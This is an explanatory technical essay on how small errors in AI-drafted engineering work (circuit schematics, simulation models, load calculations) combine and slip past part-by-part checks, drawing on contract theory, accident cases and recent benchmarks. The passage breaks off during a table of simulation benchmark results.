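# Detecting subtle compounding errors in AI-generated engineering work

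## How errors combine, and why checks on the parts can miss them

Compounding errors are two or more errors in one piece of work whose combined effect is worse than that of any one alone. They are an old problem in engineering, because different people usually design the parts of a bridge or a chemical plant and each of them sees only some of it. AI systems now do some of this design work, including drafting circuit schematics, simulation models, construction drawings and safety documents. The drafts often look competent and pass the checks that engineers apply to each part. Their errors can be ordinary, such as a load missing from a calculation or a dimension taken from last month's version. These errors are unintentional, and many would do little harm on their own.

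Reviewers also have more work to check. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures showing that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, which engineers then approve. The arrangement is the same in other engineering work, such as bridge design, when AI drafts it and a person signs it off.

### Errors, hazards and margins

An error is a value, statement or connection in a design that a correct version would not contain, or a gap where a correct version would have something. Whether an error is dangerous depends on the rest of the design, so engineers use a separate word, hazard, for a state of the whole system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material. The release is a hazard even if the wind carries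 the material away from everybody, and the plant's designers should focus on preventing it because they have some control over the release and none over the wind. By the same definition, a failed brake is only a possible cause of a hazard, such as a vehicle coming too close to other objects.

Designers leave a margin for small errors, usually measured by the safety factor, which is the calculated capacity of a part divided by the calculated demand on it. A rod that can carry 16 kilonewtons (about the weight of 1.6 tonnes) and has to carry 10 has a safety factor of 1.6. If the factor is below 1, the demand exceeds the rod's capacity. An error in either calculation can make the rod's actual safety factor much lower than the one on paper.

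An interface is the point where two parts exchange load, signal, energy or information, and it includes the assumptions each part's designer made about the other part. A bolt in a concrete slab is an interface, and so is the data line that one aircraft computer uses to send the wing flap position to another.

A part check compares one component, sheet, calculation or document section with its own requirements. A system check tests whether the parts together meet the requirement for the whole system. Part checks are easy to divide among reviewers, but a system check needs someone who can see all the parts.

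### Four ways for errors to combine

In accumulation, small errors in the same unsafe direction together use up the safety margin. For example, a calculation might slightly underestimate the weight of a roof's tiles, its insulation and the snow on it. The beams could carry the extra load from any one of these errors, but a hard winter subjects them to the combined load.

Parts can interact to cause an error even when each one meets its own specification, because the specifications can rest on conflicting assumptions. For example, a controller might stop a cooling pump whenever the pressure drops, because its designer assumed that low pressure meant a leak. But a valve upstream closes for ten seconds every hour to flush a filter, which lowers the pressure. The controller and the valve both pass their tests, yet the cooling stops every hour.

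In propagation, later steps correctly use a wrong or outdated value, so each of them looks right. Suppose an architect lengthens a beam from 6 metres to 7 after a colleague has copied the old length into the calculations. Every later step, down to the size of the bolts, is then calculated correctly for the wrong length, and a reviewer cannot detect the error from the calculation sheet alone. Li and colleagues describe the same difficulty with bibliographies, where an entry with authors, title, journal and year reads the same whether or not the paper exists, and only a search of the literature can show whether it does.

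Masking occurs when one error hides another from a check. Suppose a thermometer reads five degrees high and the alarm limit is also set five degrees too high. In a test, the alarm sounds at the right temperature. Once a technician fits an accurate thermometer, the alarm sounds five degrees above the right temperature. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, relays a real case from software that measures wafers in a semiconductor plant. When users of its data found a bug, they could correct for it on their own side, and fixing the bug then made them overcorrect.

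The categories overlap. For example, an outdated value carried through a calculation may also be one of the small errors that add up in the result.

### A hanger with five small errors

The numbers in this example are invented. A steel hanger holds up part of an equipment platform. The designer calculates the load on the hanger by multiplying three inputs: the weight per square metre, the area of platform it supports, and an allowance for vibration. The calculated safety factor is 1.6.

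All three load inputs are too low, by 8%, 10% and 12%. (The last could be a vibration allowance of 1.10 where 1.25 is right.) The strength of the hanger's cross-section is 8% too high. The load also pulls slightly off-centre, and this eccentricity bends the hanger and adds 15% to the stress in it, which the calculation ignores. An input that is 8% too low has to grow by a factor of 1/0.92 to become right, so the five corrections together are:

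$$\frac{1}{0.92} \times \frac{1}{0.90} \times \frac{1}{0.88} \times 1.08 \times 1.15 = 1.705$$

The true safety factor is 1.6 / 1.705 = 0.94, and the hanger cannot carry its load. Yet it takes all five errors to get there:

| Error | Correction | Safety factor with this error alone | Safety factor with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 8% too low | 1.087 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Area 10% too low | 1.111 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
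| Vibration allowance 12% too low | 1.136 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Section strength 8% too high | 1.080 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Eccentricity ignored, 15% more stress | 1.150 | 1.39 | 1.08 |

A reviewer might recalculate each item and accept the designer's figure if the two agree within 15%. This tolerance is reasonable, since two competent engineers can easily differ by that much on a load. All five items would pass. But if the reviewer used their own five values to calculate the safety factor, they would get 0.94 where the designer had 1.6, which is 41% lower and outside the 15% tolerance. The part check and the system check use the same information and differ only in whether the reviewer compares the individual items or the safety factor.

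Two features of the example account for much of the drop in the safety factor. First, the load inputs are multiplied together. If they had been three weights of about equal size added together, the total would have been only about 10% too low, and the safety factor would have been about 1.16 even with the other two errors. Second, every error is in the unsafe direction. If five independent errors were each equally likely to be safe or unsafe, all five would be unsafe one time in 32, and usually some would cancel. A forgotten load, however, always makes the calculated demand smaller, so if a drafter, human or machine, tends to leave things out, the resulting errors won't cancel.

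### What passing every part check proves

Even when every part passes its check exactly, with no error left within a tolerance, the whole can still be unsafe. Assume-guarantee reasoning, a theory from computer science, explains why. It describes each part by a contract, a pair (A, G), where A is what the part's designer assumes about its surroundings and G is what the part guarantees when those assumptions hold. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) likens contracts to component datasheets, which also give a performance figure and the conditions under which it applies. If A fails, the part can do anything and still meet its contract.

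*Pacti* (2023), which presents a tool for calculating with contracts, treats a part as the set of behaviours it can show, and a combination of parts as the behaviours that all of them allow. In that notation the gap between the parts and the whole is easy to write down. Let E be the surroundings of the system, S the behaviours that count as safe, and give each of n parts a contract. Part checks show that each part meets its own contract. To conclude that the whole is safe, an engineer needs two more facts:

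$$E \cap G_1 \cap \dots \cap G_n \subseteq S$$

$$E \cap \bigcap_{j \neq i} G_j \subseteq A_i \quad \text{for every part } i$$

Together, the parts' guarantees must imply safety, and the surroundings or another part must meet each assumption. Circular assumptions need extra care. If a power supply delivers steady current only while the fan runs, and the fan runs only while the current is steady, both can stop together without either breaching its contract. At least one of the two must depend on something outside the loop, such as a safe state at start-up.

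An unmet assumption can look ordinary. Suppose the maker of an anchor bolt guarantees that it will hold 10 kilonewtons if the concrete is at least 150 millimetres thick, and the slab's designer guarantees that a 120-millimetre slab will carry the floor. Both parts meet their specifications, but nobody has guaranteed 150 millimetres of concrete. In the terms of *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007), the bolt and slab are incompatible because at least one assumption fails in every possible environment.

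In the same paper, one contract dominates another if it has weaker assumptions and stronger promises, which gives a useful rule for substitutions. A new bolt that needs only 100 millimetres of concrete and holds at least as much as the old one can replace it without anyone rechecking the slab. A bolt that holds twice as much but needs 200 millimetres looks like an improvement on a parts list, but using it requires rechecking the slab.

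The other condition, that the guarantees jointly imply safety, can fail even when every assumption holds. For example, 1160 and 2245 can be added in blocks by splitting each number in the middle and adding the halves separately. Both partial sums, 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, are correct, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405 because the joining rule does not handle the carry. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained small language models on sums joined in this way. The models improved at first and then got worse, until the researchers discarded the sums in which a carry crosses the join.

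Contracts specify precisely what has to be true. When engineers have complete contracts, they can analyse the whole system from the specifications alone and know that the result will hold for any parts that meet them. In practice, designers often leave the assumptions unwritten. Shaw recalls a 1995 report by Garlan and colleagues, who tried to build a system from software components designed for reuse. The components' message formats did not match, and the developers of several components had each assumed that their own would control the program's main loop. The developers had documented their work in good faith, but they didn't know that these features would clash with other people's components.

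A written interface can leave out the logic that determines what a signal means. Leveson and Thomas take an example from Bartley and Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration, about a signal called "flaps extended" that passes between aircraft systems. "True" could mean that both wing flaps have reached the first notch, or only that both have left the "up" position. It could also mean either of these things about the pilot's lever instead of the flaps. The flaps leave "up" almost at once but may need 5 to 10 seconds to reach the notch, and after a hydraulic failure the lever no longer shows where they are. The interface document specifies details such as the signal's format and timing, but not the logic that produces it. The team in charge of the flaps can therefore change that logic without changing the document, and the designers of the receiving systems will not hear of it.

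### Accidents in which every part worked

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that such mismatches cause a distinct and growing class of accidents, in which each component operates as its designers planned. Her lecture notes, *System Safety*, call these component interaction accidents. The notes distinguish them from component failure accidents, which fit the traditional picture of an accident: a valve sticks or a pipe corrodes, and one failure leads to the next.

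Her clearest case is a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should leave all controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and left the controls alone, as instructed. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low flow. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere. No component had failed, so more reliable components would not have helped. Leaving the controls unchanged was safe only when the plant could safely stay in its current state, and the specifications did not limit the instruction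 to those times.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander fits the other condition, the unmet assumption. Sensors on the landing legs were to report touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The sensors also produce false signals when the legs unfold, which was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the requirements left this out because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. Neither the early start nor the false signals would have done harm alone, because the signals mattered only if a program was reading them.

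Leveson concludes from cases like these that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can establish the reliability of a single valve, meaning the probability that it behaves as specified over time and under given conditions. But she considers the phrase "safety of the valve" meaningless without information about the plant around it.

Leveson and Thomas themselves set limits on this strong claim. Analysis part by part works when the components operate independently, behave the same alone as in the system, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that an analyst can study in pairs and add up. For example, an analyst can find the weight of a complicated object by weighing its pieces and adding the results. Leveson and Thomas consider these conditions close enough to true for many of the electromechanical systems of the past. Leveson writes that most accidents related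 to software have been of the interaction type, but she supports the statement with cases and gives no count. The cases prove that such accidents happen, even to competent organisations, but a reviewer can't use them to estimate what share of dangerous designs are dangerous because of interactions.

### Pairs, triples and the failures on record

Checking parts in combination can catch dangers that arise from how they interact, but the number of combinations makes this slow. A design with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a design with 20 parts has 190 pairs. It also has 1,140 sets of three and 4,845 sets of four. At ten minutes per check, checking the 20 parts individually takes a little over three hours, checking every pair takes almost 32 hours, and checking every set of three takes 190 hours.

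Drawings show which parts connect, so a reviewer can skip many pairs, but some of the pairs that matter are not on the drawings. In 2013 the lithium-ion batteries of an airliner malfunctioned. The aircraft had fans and valves to clear the smoke, but according to Leveson and Thomas, the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so the valves could not move. Smoke clearance and battery power would be far apart on a list of functions. Independent reviewers can miss errors too. An independent review passed the design of the Florida footbridge that collapsed in 2018.

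Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have studied how large the combinations have to be to cause software failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each recorded failure to occur. If a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives a real example, a failure that appeared only when the altitude setting was 0 metres and the flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute.

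Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, put the results of six studies side by side. The figures are the percentage of failures that the given number of conditions, or fewer, sufficed to trigger:

| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
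| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted errors) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six conditions, and in every row but the last at least 87% needed three or fewer. The NASA row is based on 329 error reports from one large system under development. The medical row covers 15 years of recalls, but only 109 of the 342 recall reports had enough detail to count the conditions. Where a browser or server report was unclear, the researchers counted cautiously, so some of the high numbers may be too high. In a separate set of 3,045 denial-of-service weaknesses, which are flaws that let an attacker make a program unavailable, 93% needed only a single condition.

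These results make the search more manageable than the counts suggest, because one test covers many combinations at once. Three on-off switches have eight possible settings, but four tests cover every pair: one with all switches off, and the three with exactly two on. For any two switches, these tests include off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on. The saving grows quickly with the number of switches. Thirty-four switches have about 17 billion settings, and Kuhn and colleagues need 33 tests to cover every triple. For n variables with v values each, the number of tests that cover all combinations of t variables grows in proportion to $v^t \log n$. Adding variables therefore requires few extra tests, but covering larger combinations requires many more, which is why it matters so much that six conditions were enough.

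The English reactor shows how this could apply outside software. Its accident required an alarm at a particular moment in the batch. A team that tested every type of alarm in every phase of the process, in a simulation or on paper, would have routinely covered the dangerous case of any alarm just after the catalyst was added.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. They come from programs that people wrote more than fifteen years ago, and applying them to drawings or safety documents relies on analogy. The method needs something to run and a way to recognise a wrong result. Kuhn and colleagues warn that it may work less well where the order of events matters, and that testers must first sort continuous quantities into a few classes. Failure records also include only failures that somebody has seen, so they may be missing one that requires nine conditions. NIST's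 summary page, *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, states that there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

The studies also count the conditions that trigger failures, which are different from the errors that cause them. The first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996, used software carried over from Ariane 4. Kuhn and colleagues list its loss as a failure with a single triggering condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4 had reached. Leveson lists it among the accidents in which the components met their requirements. Both descriptions are right, because the old software and the new trajectory together created the fault, and one ordinary flight was then enough to expose it. Similarly, the full load is enough to reveal the hanger's five errors, without any rare coincidence.

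### Counting errors in a chain

Discussions of errors in long AI tasks often use a different calculation. If each step goes wrong with probability p, the chance that n steps all go right is $(1-p)^n$. With an error rate of 1% per step, a chain of 100 steps is free of error 37% of the time. At 5%, the figure is 0.6%. Li and colleagues show that the formula still gives a lower bound when the steps are not independent, as long as each step has at least a 1 − p chance of being right given that all earlier ones were right.

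It counts errors whether or not anyone catches them. In an illustration by the same authors, a task has 100 steps with an error rate of 5% each, and a checkpoint follows every 13 steps. Each checkpoint repairs a wrong state at least 99% of the time and leaves a correct one unchanged. At least one error is almost certain, but the chance that at least one checkpoint misses an error is at most 3.8%. The constant error rate is also a simplification. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Sinha and colleagues in which earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that do not reason at length before they answer. One reasoning model, Qwen3, stayed fairly stable up to turn 100.

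The formula $(1-p)^n$ also leaves out how errors combine. If two of the hanger's five errors were reversed, so that the area and the vibration allowance were too high by the same ratios by which they had been too low, there would still be five errors of the same size. The formula would give the same answer, but the safety factor would be 1.50 instead of 0.94. For the reactor in England, the formula does not reflect the danger at all, because each component did what its specification required and the chain therefore had no errors when checked against those specifications.

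## Generated circuit schematics: errors at the connections

A circuit schematic is a diagram of a device's electronic components and the connections between their pins. Each connection is an interface, usually between components from different manufacturers, who state their assumptions in datasheets, some more than 100 pages long. Errors are often found only after the board has been made. Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) estimate in *DRCY* that a corrected production run costs tens of thousands of dollars and causes a delay of weeks to months.

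*pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026; Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the sensor maker Bosch Sensortec) describes a system that drafts schematics from written requests. The paper reports the system's failures in enough detail to show where the errors occur.

### From a written request to a schematic

Requests range in size from a filter to a battery-powered motion logger. A language model called the synthesis agent identifies the functional blocks a request needs and searches for components in the library of KiCad, a free circuit design program. The search returns exact pin names, so the model doesn't have to supply them from memory. For unfamiliar components, another tool finds the datasheet and has a model summarise it in batches of up to 45 pages. The merged summary covers what each pin does and which resistors, capacitors and other supporting components the part needs.

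The agent then writes the circuit as a short Python program. One line might add a 10-kilohm resistor, and another might join one of its pins to a net, a set of electrically connected pins. Running the program triggers deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same circuit. They reject unknown components and pins that don't exist, and include an electrical rule check for faults such as a required pin with no connection.

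A circuit that passes the earlier checks goes to the validation agent, a language model that compares it with the request and the datasheet summaries. The agent looks for faults that those checks cannot detect, such as a missing capacitor or two swapped wires, and returns a list of problems for the synthesis agent to fix. The cycle repeats until the circuit passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts. King and colleagues use a language model for this step because many of these circuits are hard to simulate. Microcontrollers and digital sensors often have no simulation model at the schematic level.

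### How often the schematics worked

The test had 20 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from a pair of resistors to a logger with 34 components. Four language models attempted each task five times, producing 400 circuits. A program compared each circuit with a reference design, allowing for optional parts and interchangeable pins, and counted only an exact match as a success.

The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had a 0.90 probability of succeeding on its first attempt. It never failed a basic or easy task, but its success rate fell to 0.91 on medium tasks and 0.72 on hard ones. It solved every task at least once in five attempts, but a user with five candidates still has to work out which is right.

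Expert reviewers labelled the same 400 circuits as working or not working and agreed with the program on 97.5% of them. In all ten disagreements, the program rejected a circuit that the expert considered workable. The experts labelled 115 circuits as not working. The best model produced 8 of these and the weakest produced 44, out of 100 circuits each.

The program also calculated a similarity score between 0 and 1. On hard tasks, the best model's average score rounds to 1.00, even though more than a quarter of its circuits did not match. King and colleagues see such near misses as useful starting points for an expert, which is fair for a first draft. But the score is a poor measure of how dangerous an error is. Component values account for a fifth of the score, so one wrong resistor in an otherwise perfect 34-component design lowers it by 0.2/34, or about 0.006, even if that resistor sets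 a battery's charging current.

### The faults in the 115 failed circuits

King and colleagues sorted the faults into five categories, using an automatic method to assign the labels. A circuit can appear in several rows:

| Fault | Failed circuits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting component missing, unnecessary or of the wrong type | 68 | 59.1% |
| Wrong connection between subsystems | 46 | 40.0% |
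| Wrong value of a supporting component | 39 | 33.9% |
| Wrong arrangement of parts within a block | 31 | 27.0% |
| Wrong configuration of an adjustable component | 26 | 22.6% |

The models usually chose a sensible overall design but got details wrong. Typical faults were swapped wires on a data interface, wrong resistor values around a voltage regulator, and missing capacitors or pull-up resistors (which hold a data line at the supply voltage while no component is pulling it low).

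The rows add up to 210, so the average failed circuit had 1.8 kinds of fault. Small tasks tended to have one kind of fault, while larger designs had several. The two-resistor task, for example, failed only through wrong values. Of the 14 failed versions of the motion logger, 10 had a wrong configuration, 9 had a supporting component missing or of the wrong type, 9 had a wrong arrangement within a block, and 4 had a wrong connection between subsystems. A long-range radio sensor with a similar battery charger had high rates of all five kinds of fault. Across the 20 tasks, the failure rate rose with the number of components (a correlation of 0.86).

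King and colleagues call the logger and the radio sensor cases of "compounding design breakdown". The labels show that errors occur together, but not that they make each other worse. The number of labels also doesn't match the number of mistakes, since a single mistake can get two labels and three wrong resistors get only one. To find errors that make each other worse, someone would have to correct the faults one at a time and check what effect the remaining ones still have.

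Better models made fewer but subtler errors. As obvious connection mistakes became rarer, a larger share of the faults were in supporting components and their values. These faults are less likely to stop the circuit from working altogether, which is good for prototyping, but switching the board on is also less likely to reveal them.

### What the validation agent caught and missed

King and colleagues don't report how many faults the validation agent caught, so its detection rate is unknown. The 115 failures are those that remained at the end of the process, including any from runs that hit the limit on attempts. Most are the kinds of fault the agent is supposed to find: swapped interface wires, missing pull-ups and capacitors, and wrong configuration pins.

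One possible reason is that the validator and the designer use the same information. In each run, the same language model wrote the datasheet summaries, designed the circuit and validated it. If a summary gives the wrong reference voltage for a regulator, the designer can calculate the resistor values correctly from that number and the validator can confirm the calculation. The error would then propagate, though the published results do not show how often this happened.

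The agent does not reliably assess heat, start-up behaviour or tolerance stacking, in which small deviations in several components add up. Stricter validation also risks false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of chip code rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs.

### What an electrical rule check tests

KiCad's *Reference manual* describes an electrical rule check that looks for incorrect and missing connections. The check gives each pin a type, such as output, power input or passive, and looks up which types may share a net. Altium's *Electrical Rules Check*, the guide to a commercial equivalent, gives the example of two joined outputs, which would normally be an error because each can try to set a different voltage. Two joined passive pins are fine.

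Both pins of a resistor are passive whatever its value, so the check cannot flag a wrong value. Swapped data wires can also pass if the pins have compatible types. Dumont and colleagues similarly point out that the check confirms that a microcontroller's reset pin is connected, but not that it is connected to the reset circuit in the datasheet.

*PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier that checks electrical rules first, then the role of each pin, the arrangement of each block and the power supply. Of the medium and hard designs, 84.9% passed the electrical rules alone, but 72.4% passed the full verifier. For easy designs, the figures were 98.3% and 88.1%. Senior engineers who judged a sample without seeing the full verifier's verdicts found faults in 6.7% of the designs it had accepted.

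People can also override the check. The electronics engineer Eve Redero reports in *A Love Letter to... KiCAD ERC* that she found leftover warnings in designs she reviewed, and others that the designers had dismissed without good reason.

### A 5-volt supply for a 3.6-volt sensor

This example uses invented numbers. An adjustable regulator compares a fraction of its output with an internal reference voltage. Resistor R1 runs from the output to the feedback pin, and R2 runs from the feedback pin to ground. The regulator adjusts its output until the feedback pin is at the reference voltage, which gives:

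$$V_{out} = V_{ref}\left(1 + \frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)$$

The reference is 0.8 V and the design needs a 3.3 V output, so R1/R2 should be 3.125, for example 50 kilohms over 16 kilohms. The drafter uses 84 kilohms over 16 kilohms, perhaps because the datasheet's example circuit is for a 5 V supply. That makes the ratio 5.25 and the output 0.8 × (1 + 5.25) = 5.0 V.

This 5 V supply feeds a sensor rated for at most 3.6 V. The regulator block matches its datasheet, which allows a 5 V output. The sensor block also matches its datasheet, with the supply pin, ground pin and capacitor in the right places. The electrical rule check reports no error because a power output is connected to a power input. The net may even be named "+3V3", since the name doesn't affect the voltage. If the pull-up resistors on the data lines use the same supply, they also bring 5 V to the microcontroller's pins.

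The two blocks are hazardous together because the sensor's designer assumed at most 3.6 V and the regulator delivers 5.0 V. A reviewer who checks each block separately can miss the error. To find it, the reviewer has to calculate the voltage from the resistors on the schematic and compare it with the limit of every part on that net.

DRCY, an AI review tool that Dumont and colleagues' company sells, covers part of this gap. It divides each schematic page into functional groups, such as a regulator with its resistors and capacitors, and compares each group with the datasheets of its components. A reviewer of the regulator group could calculate 5.0 V and notice that this doesn't match the 3.3 V in the net's name. But if the net had a neutral name such as "VSENSOR", the reviewer would need the sensor's limit to detect the error, and the sensor could be in another group. Dumont and colleagues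 give no accuracy figures for the tool.

### A battery charger with two errors

The numbers here are also invented. A lithium-ion cell accepts a charging current of up to 500 milliamps. A resistor on one pin of the charger chip sets the current. A 2-kilohm resistor sets it to 500 milliamps, and a 1-kilohm resistor sets it to 1,000. A thermistor, which is a resistor whose value changes with temperature, sits against the cell and connects to another pin. The chip stops charging when the thermistor indicates more than 45 °C.

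The schematic contains two errors. The current resistor is 1 kilohm, which doubles the current. The temperature pin connects to a fixed 10-kilohm resistor, which the chip reads as a constant 25 °C. Suppose the room is at 30 °C and the correct current warms the cell by 5 degrees. Heating in a resistance grows with the square of the current, so the doubled current warms the cell by about 20 degrees:

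| | Thermistor on the cell | Fixed resistor |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mA | Cell reaches 35 °C | Cell reaches 35 °C, with no cut-off |
| 1,000 mA | Charger stops at 45 °C | Cell heads for 50 °C and charging continues |

If only the current is wrong, the thermistor limits the cell's temperature. The high current may still wear the cell out early, but the charger keeps stopping, which gives somebody a reason to look for the cause. If only the temperature sensing is wrong, the correct current keeps the cell cool in an ordinary room, although a hot car could still overheat it. With both errors, the cell has neither safeguard. The fixed resistor also hides the wrong current in a bench test, because the charger no longer stops and the battery charges quickly.

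Both settings can pass a part check, because the chip supports 1,000 milliamps and its datasheet may recommend a fixed resistor for products without a thermistor. Only the cell's datasheet shows that the current is too high, and the battery symbol on a schematic may not identify the cell.

Two of King and colleagues' hard tasks come close to this situation by design. The requests for the motion logger and the radio sensor both ask for a lithium-ion charger with no thermistor, with its safety timer off and the current set to 500 milliamps. These can be legitimate choices, but neither request gives the cell's capacity. Many small cells should charge at no more than about the current that would fill them in an hour. A circuit that matches the reference exactly might therefore suit a 1,000 milliamp-hour cell but be dangerous with a 150 milliamp-hour cell, for which 500 milliamps is far too much.

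### Other tests of generated boards

Results vary greatly with the test. In *HWE-Bench*, Qiu, Xiao and Pan (2026) gave six models 300 design tasks from public hardware projects. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a pass rate of 78% on static checks and 68% in simulation, but only 8.15% of its complete designs were correct. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to models neglecting consistency between modules.

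One of their cases supports that explanation. In a design for a soldering station, a model connected a power transistor's control pin to a driver transistor in one module and directly to the microcontroller in another. The conflict disappeared when the researchers made the model first write out the signal's path and the role of each component along it.

The gap in the scores is weaker evidence because it could arise without any interaction. If a design has a 78% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, it has only an 8% chance of passing all ten. The benchmark also applies fixed rules to a task with many valid solutions, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so some rejected designs may have been usable.

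Newer models and more specific feedback have raised the scores. In Zou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 passed 79.3% of 165 tasks based on public schematics, and 70.7% of the hard ones, with up to three rounds of correction in which the verifier identified the wrong pins. On a separate set of 62 tasks, the smaller model Gemma-4-31B passed 81.3% with pin-level feedback, but only 60.4% when the feedback gave just the category of error. The same verifier guided the corrections and decided which designs passed, and the engineers found faults in some of the designs it accepted, so these pass rates include some faulty designs.

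The next stage is routing, in which a program or engineer lays out the copper tracks on the board. *PCBWorld* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) introduces a routing test that gives AI agents the results of KiCad's layout checks as they work. *PCBRouteAgent* (2026) reports clean results on 94.9%, 100% and 40% of the boards in three sets of real designs from that test. Some boards had every connection in place, but their routing did not account for differential pairs, which are two tracks that carry opposite versions of a signal and usually have to run side by side at matching lengths. A pair can fail to work as intended even if both tracks connect the right pins.

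### Hardware and software designed together

*HSCO-Bench* (Tsai, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on an interface between hardware and software. The agent receives a program, such as an image classifier, and decides which part of it is slow. It then designs a circuit, called an accelerator, to do that part faster, and writes the driver, the software that sends data to the circuit and reads the results. It also adds the accelerator to a complete chip design. The researchers run the result on a reprogrammable chip and compare its output with that of the original program.

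The circuit and its driver can easily be mismatched. The platform assigns addresses to an accelerator's settings in reverse order, so the first setting on the list gets the highest address. A driver that assumed the first setting had the lowest address would send correct values to the wrong places, and neither the circuit nor the driver would look wrong on its own. The instructions explain this rule and others for the number format and the layout of shared memory.

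Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on seven of the ten programs, GPT-5.4 on five, and Kimi-K2.5 on none. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded on one each, but neither success added hardware or increased speed. Many failures were coding errors that stopped the hardware or software from compiling, but others were mismatches between parts of the system. Gemini often did not update the number that identifies an accelerator to the rest of the system, and its test programs did not match the interfaces of its own circuits. GPT-5.4 had trouble with direct memory access, in which a circuit reads and writes memory without going through the processor, and with data alignment in those transfers. Claude's few failures mostly came late, when the software hung or gave wrong numbers.

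Simulation and the final run exposed many of these mismatches, because both halves had to work together and the correct output was known. Schematics from pcbGPT usually get no such test until somebody builds the board. Tsai and colleagues also added a script that compares identification numbers across the whole system and resolves clashes before the build, because each agent works in isolation and can choose a number that another accelerator already uses.

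## Generated simulation models that run and are wrong

A simulation model specifies the bodies in a machine or structure, how they connect, where they rest and what loads act on them. A program called a solver then calculates how the bodies move or deform. Engineers can use this to test a whole design before anybody builds it, a check that most generated schematics never get. But language models now write simulation models too. If a language model puts a joint in the wrong place, the solver may still produce smooth, plausible results for a different machine from the one the engineer asked about.

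*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) measures how often generated simulation models run but are wrong. Its benchmark, MecEng, comes mainly from the University of Innsbruck. In each of its 84 tasks, a language model writes a mechanical simulation from a text description.

### How MecEng marks a simulation

Fifty of the tasks involve rigid bodies and range from a mass on a spring to a four-wheeled car. The other 34 involve flexible bodies, with 22 covering single parts, such as a bearing block, and 12 covering assemblies of such parts. Each task description is a template, usually with 5 to 10 gaps, that a program fills with random values for quantities such as mass, length and stiffness. The language model selects the components it needs from a list, receives short instructions for using them, and writes a script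 for Exudyn, a simulation program. An expert's script for the same task uses the same values.

If the generated script runs to the end, a marking program compares it with the expert's. The program turns each simulation into a graph whose nodes are the bodies, joints, loads and attachment points, with a link wherever one refers to another. It counts the nodes and links, then tests whether both graphs connect the same types of item in the same pattern. After these structural checks, it compares the values stored in the nodes, such as masses and joint axes.

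The other comparison uses the numerical solution, meaning the positions of all bodies at every time step. If $q_{t,i}$ is coordinate $i$ at step $t$, the two solutions match when

$$\sqrt{\sum_{t,i}\left(q_{t,i}^{\text{generated}} - q_{t,i}^{\text{expert}}\right)^2} \le 10^{-5}$$

Each comparison can catch errors that the other misses. A force that follows a custom formula affects only the solution, because the graph does not include the formula. A wrong rotational inertia on a body that never turns affects only the graph.

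For flexible parts, the program also compares the material, the shape and the names of the connection points. The mass must be within 1% of the expert's, and the three lowest eigenfrequencies, at which the part naturally vibrates, within 5%. Eigenfrequencies depend on the part's stiffness and where it is held, so a bracket with a hole in the wrong place can have the right mass and still fail the eigenfrequency check.

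### Crashes and silent errors

Each language model attempted each of the 50 rigid-body tasks with 20 sets of random values, for a total of 1,000 attempts. Gemma-4-31B did best of the 32 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It passed every comparison in 86.0% of attempts when it reasoned before answering. Claude Opus 4.8, the better of the two proprietary models, reached 91.4%.

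The results also show how the failures split between scripts that stopped with an error and scripts that ran. The open-weight models in this table had reasoning switched off or set low:

| Language model | Did not run to the end | Ran but failed a comparison | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 open-weight models, average | 31.7% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| Best eight open-weight models, average | 9.9% | 17.1% | 73.0% |
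| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 12.9% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 91.4% |

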